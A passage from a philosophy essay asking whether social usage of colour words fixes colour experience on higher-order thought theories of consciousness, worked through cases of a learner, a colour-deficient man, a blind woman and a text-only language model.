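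People sort samples inconsistently near a border, which is a problem for the obvious proposal that Nora's sorting fixes the range of her concept. If she puts sample 11 with the reds on Monday and with the oranges on Tuesday, the proposal implies that the range has shrunk overnight, though it is doubtful that sample 10 looks any different to her.

### Comparing shades

Comparisons avoid both this problem and the dependence on neighbors. If Nora's higher-order thought represents her experience as lying between two others, it doesn't matter where she or anyone else draws the border of red. The thought that one sample is redder than another doesn't depend on the border either, because it concerns a direction along the row, which is the same whether red stops at 8 or at 11.

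This is the best reply for Rosenthal, since he already uses comparisons to explain how people are aware of fine shades. It works less well when sample 10 is alone on the table, because Nora must then compare it with something she remembers, such as the color of a persimmon. But PERSIMMON may also be a deferential concept for her, and if she is wrong about which fruits are persimmons, we again have to decide whose usage counts. She could avoid the problem by remembering a particular fruit, whatever its name.

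Rosenthal also thinks that a person can be aware of a state simply as one of seeing red, with no comparison or specific shade. The border of red then matters again. He could say that people with normal vision always make some comparison, however rough, but then the public concept would matter less to experience than his wine-tasting examples suggest.

### Letting the visual state supply the quality

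Coleman's quotational theory and Lau's pointer theory don't require a descriptive concept of seeing red, so the usage of Nora's neighbors poses no problem for them. Her visual state and what it is like for her to be in it are the same in both communities. Usage affects only what she later says and thinks about the experience.

At least on Berger and Brown's account, what the visual state represents doesn't depend on usage either. They propose that a state with the quality of mental red represents red because its place among the person's other visual states matches red's place among the colors. Nora can tell the same samples apart in both communities, so her visual states represent the same colors in both.

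Rocco Gennaro defends a version of higher-order thought theory in which the content of the thought includes the visual state itself. Berger and Brown classify his version as wide because the content depends on the thought's relation to its target, the visual state. But that target is another state of the same person, so a theory can be wide in this sense without implying that her neighbors' vocabulary affects her experience.

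### Burge on knowing one's own thoughts

Social externalism raises a related problem about self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) explains that if a person's surroundings help determine what she thinks, it can seem that she couldn't know by reflection alone whether her thought was about elms or beeches.

Burge replied in 1988 with examples such as "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a set of course notes, quotes this example and explains why he calls such judgments self-verifying. Anyone who makes the judgment thereby thinks that writing requires concentration, which makes the judgment true. They don't first have to find out what gave them the concept WRITING. Burge compares this with perception, where people can know by looking that a table is in front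 of them without knowing what makes such knowledge possible.

Nora can therefore know that she is thinking that a scarf is red, even though her neighbors help settle what RED applies to. The same concept occurs in her thought about the scarf and in her thought about that thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, she necessarily meets the conditions for thinking the thought about the scarf when she attributes it to herself.

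The thought "I see red" is different because, on Rosenthal's theory, it doesn't contain the visual state it is about, whereas a thought can contain another thought. Nora could think "I see red" with her eyes shut. When she thinks it while looking at sample 10, it is false by her community's usage. Since thinking it doesn't make it true, Burge's explanation doesn't apply. The course notes add, following Paul Boghossian, that the explanation also doesn't cover a person's long-standing beliefs and desires, her fears, or what she was thinking a moment ago.

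Burge's broader 2011 account also covers perceptual states and pain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that authoritative judgments about one's own mind can be wrong only if the person misuses some capacity or the capacity malfunctions. Perception, by contrast, can mislead someone whose eyes and brain are working perfectly, for example if somebody manipulates the light. Nora's mistake might count as a misuse, since she doesn't fully understand the concept she is applying. But this account concerns her right to rely on judgments about her visual state, and it doesn't imply that those judgments make the state appear as it does.

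Coleman's theory would bring sensations closer to the thoughts Burge discussed in 1988, because Nora can't have a thought that contains her visual state without being in that state. Awareness of a sensation would then be as secure as awareness of a thought, but only because the higher-order thought no longer uses a concept Nora could have got from other people.

### A learner who misplaces the border with orange

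Many people who are still learning color words make mistakes like Nora's. *Self-Knowledge*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, allows that people may misjudge which conscious states they are in because they haven't fully mastered a concept, citing Burge's 1979 paper. It also describes someone who gradually goes from feeling cold to feeling warm. At some point she can't know whether she still feels cold, even if she has mastered the concept. A learner who has been told that red ends at sample 8 may likewise be unsure whether she is seeing red when she looks at a sample near that border.

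Suppose a teacher tells Nora where red ends, and she looks at sample 10 again and thinks "I see orange." By her community's usage, her earlier thought that she saw red was false and her new thought is true. By her own usage, both thoughts are true, but "red" in the first covers samples 1 to 11 and "orange" in the second covers 9 to 20. On either interpretation, the lesson should change what it is like for her to see the sample. Appealing to narrow content therefore makes Nora's experience independent of changes in her neighbors' vocabulary, but not of changes in her own.

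If comparisons settle the content, or if the visual state supplies the quality, the sample can look the same as it did before the lesson. Learners would probably report that it does, saying that they had used the wrong word, not that the sample had come to look more orange. Rosenthal could reply that they had forgotten how the sample looked before. Researchers could test this by having learners match the sample to a color on a screen before and after the lesson. But Raffman's experiment suggests that people's matches can follow differences they aren't aware of, so an unchanged match wouldn't prove that the appearance was unchanged.

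### A speaker who can't tell some reds from greens

People with red-green color deficiency learn the word "red" from the same speakers as everyone else. They can often name the colors of familiar things correctly by relying on brightness and on what color such things usually are. If a man can't tell a certain tomato from a certain leaf by color, on Rosenthal's account the two produce the same mental quality in him, though they produce different ones in Nora.

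Suppose he recognizes the tomato and thinks, without being aware of any reasoning, "I see red." By his community's usage, this means he is in the state people with normal vision are in when they look at tomatoes. The thought is false, but on Rosenthal's theory its content would still determine what it is like for him. A concept he got from other people would then make the tomato look to him as it looks to Nora, which his eyes can't do. The leaf would likewise look green as soon as he recognized it as a leaf.

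Some evidence suggests that knowledge can affect how things look. Rosenthal mentions the memory color effect, in which a gray banana elicits a yellow mental quality. But people with normal vision also have that quality when they see yellow things. The man's knowledge would have to give him a quality that he never gets from looking at anything.

More plausibly, the concept he has by deference lets him say what color the tomato is, while the tomato and the leaf still look the same color to him. We can say this if his visual state supplies the quality, or if the only part of his conception that counts is his ability to tell samples apart. Comparisons support this description only if he makes them with his own experiences. He could also describe an experience in words as lying between two of Nora's, and that description might pick out an experience he can't have.

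### Thoughts about seeing when there is no seeing

Someone blind from birth who has no visual states can never be in the state of seeing red. If she had a higher-order thought that she was seeing red, the thought would have no target. Rosenthal allows for such thoughts, and in 2011 Block argued that they make Rosenthal's theory incoherent. On Block's reading, the theory says both that a suitable higher-order thought is sufficient for a conscious state and that a state must be the object of such a thought to be conscious. Suppose a higher-order thought has no target and no other state is the object of a higher-order thought. The first claim then implies that there is a conscious state, and the second implies that there is none.

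Rosenthal replied in the same year, in a passage that Brown and Mandik quote. He holds that for there to be something it is like for a person to be in a state is just for it to seem to her that she is in it, and that a higher-order thought is enough for this "even if that state doesn't occur". He can accept a weaker version of Block's second claim, that an existing visual state becomes conscious only if the person has a suitable thought about it. Berger and Brown compare thoughts without targets to hallucinations, in which a person seems to see something that isn't there. In another paper, *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, they observe that many theorists assume consciousness to be a feature of mental states that actually exist. Block's contradiction depends on that assumption.

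But Rosenthal's reply makes the target state oddly unimportant. Brown and Mandik conclude that even when a person has a pain sensation, the sensation is "entirely irrelevant" to what it is like for her, because her higher-order thought would have been enough without it.

The reply also has a surprising consequence for the blind woman, though this is an inference from the theory, not Rosenthal's own example. If she has SEEING RED by deference, she seems to have the concepts she needs to think "I see red". If she had this thought in the right way, it would be for her as if she saw red. Mary could likewise find out what it is like to see red without leaving her room.

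Normally the blind woman doesn't believe that she is seeing anything, and merely considering the thought that she is seeing red is not enough. But suppose a surgeon gives her an implant and mistakenly tells her that she is now seeing red. If she believes him and knows that she is relying on his report and expertise, Rosenthal's condition on inference excludes her thought.

However, people often believe what they hear without reasoning about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on Burge's view, our most basic warrant for accepting what others tell us does not come from inference. The woman might therefore take the surgeon's word without inferring anything. Rosenthal would have to add that the thought must not seem to her to rest on testimony. This addition would be natural, since the point of the condition is that her awareness of her state should seem direct.

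Even with this addition, the condition concerns only how the thought arises. Suppose a stray discharge in the woman's brain suddenly convinces her that she is seeing red, and it doesn't seem to her that she inferred this or heard it from anyone. The theory implies that she then has a color experience, and that this experience is like seeing red if her community's usage settles the content of her thought.

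On an imaginary planet, the colors of things are swapped, so that blood and tomatoes are green, and people call the color of blood "red". A blind woman there could have heard all the same sentences and have exactly the same brain. If the same discharge occurred, her experience would be like seeing green. Her neighbors could determine the whole color for her, while Nora's could affect only a color's borders.

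If only the blind woman's conception counts, the two women have the same experience. But their conception is something like "the state people are in when they look at blood, which is more like seeing orange than like seeing blue". It is hard to see how being convinced that she was in such a state would make anything look red or green to her. Rosenthal could say that the description would produce a vague appearance of color, since appearances vary in how specific they are. If he instead says that the thought must contain a concept connected in some way to the person's own vision, he concedes that a purely deferential concept isn't enough. On Coleman's and Lau's theories, the discharge would produce only a false belief, because she has no visual state for a higher-order thought to quote or point to.

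### A text-only model that writes "I see red"

A text-only model can write "I see red", but higher-order thought theory would apply to it only if it also had a thought about itself. Suppose it has such a thought, and has the concept SEEING RED by deferring to the people who wrote its training text. The model has no visual states, so its thought would have no target.

The condition on inference rules out less for a model than for a blind person. If a model isn't aware of any of its own inferences, none of its thoughts will seem to it to rest on one, so it will meet the condition automatically. A model that took the sentence from a novel could therefore pass, although the blind woman would fail if she knew that she was relying on the surgeon's report. Rosenthal could deny that such a model has any thought about itself, but then that denial, rather than the condition on inference, would exclude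 the model.

Human usage can settle what "seeing red" applies to, so a change in usage could make it correct to describe a model's internal states as "seeing red" without changing which states the model is in. When the Supreme Court changed what "vegetable" covered in tax law, tomatoes themselves stayed the same. Similarly, if people began to say that a camera was seeing red whenever it detected light of certain wavelengths, that description could become true without any change in the camera.

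If a community's usage fixed the content of a model's higher-order thoughts, and this content fixed what it was like for the model, usage could have the much stranger effect of giving identical models different experiences. Suppose engineers on Earth and on the planet with swapped colors train two identical models on the same sentences. One model's word "red" refers to red and the other's to green. If both had a suitable higher-order thought that they were seeing red, it would be like seeing red for one and like seeing green for the other, although every number in the two models was the same.

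This result is as hard to accept in the case of models as it is in the case of the two blind women. It counts against the view that usage fixes how a state appears, but not against the claim that a model's words can refer to human experiences. To find out whether anything appears to a model, we would have to examine its internal states and how it keeps track of them, not how people use the word "red".
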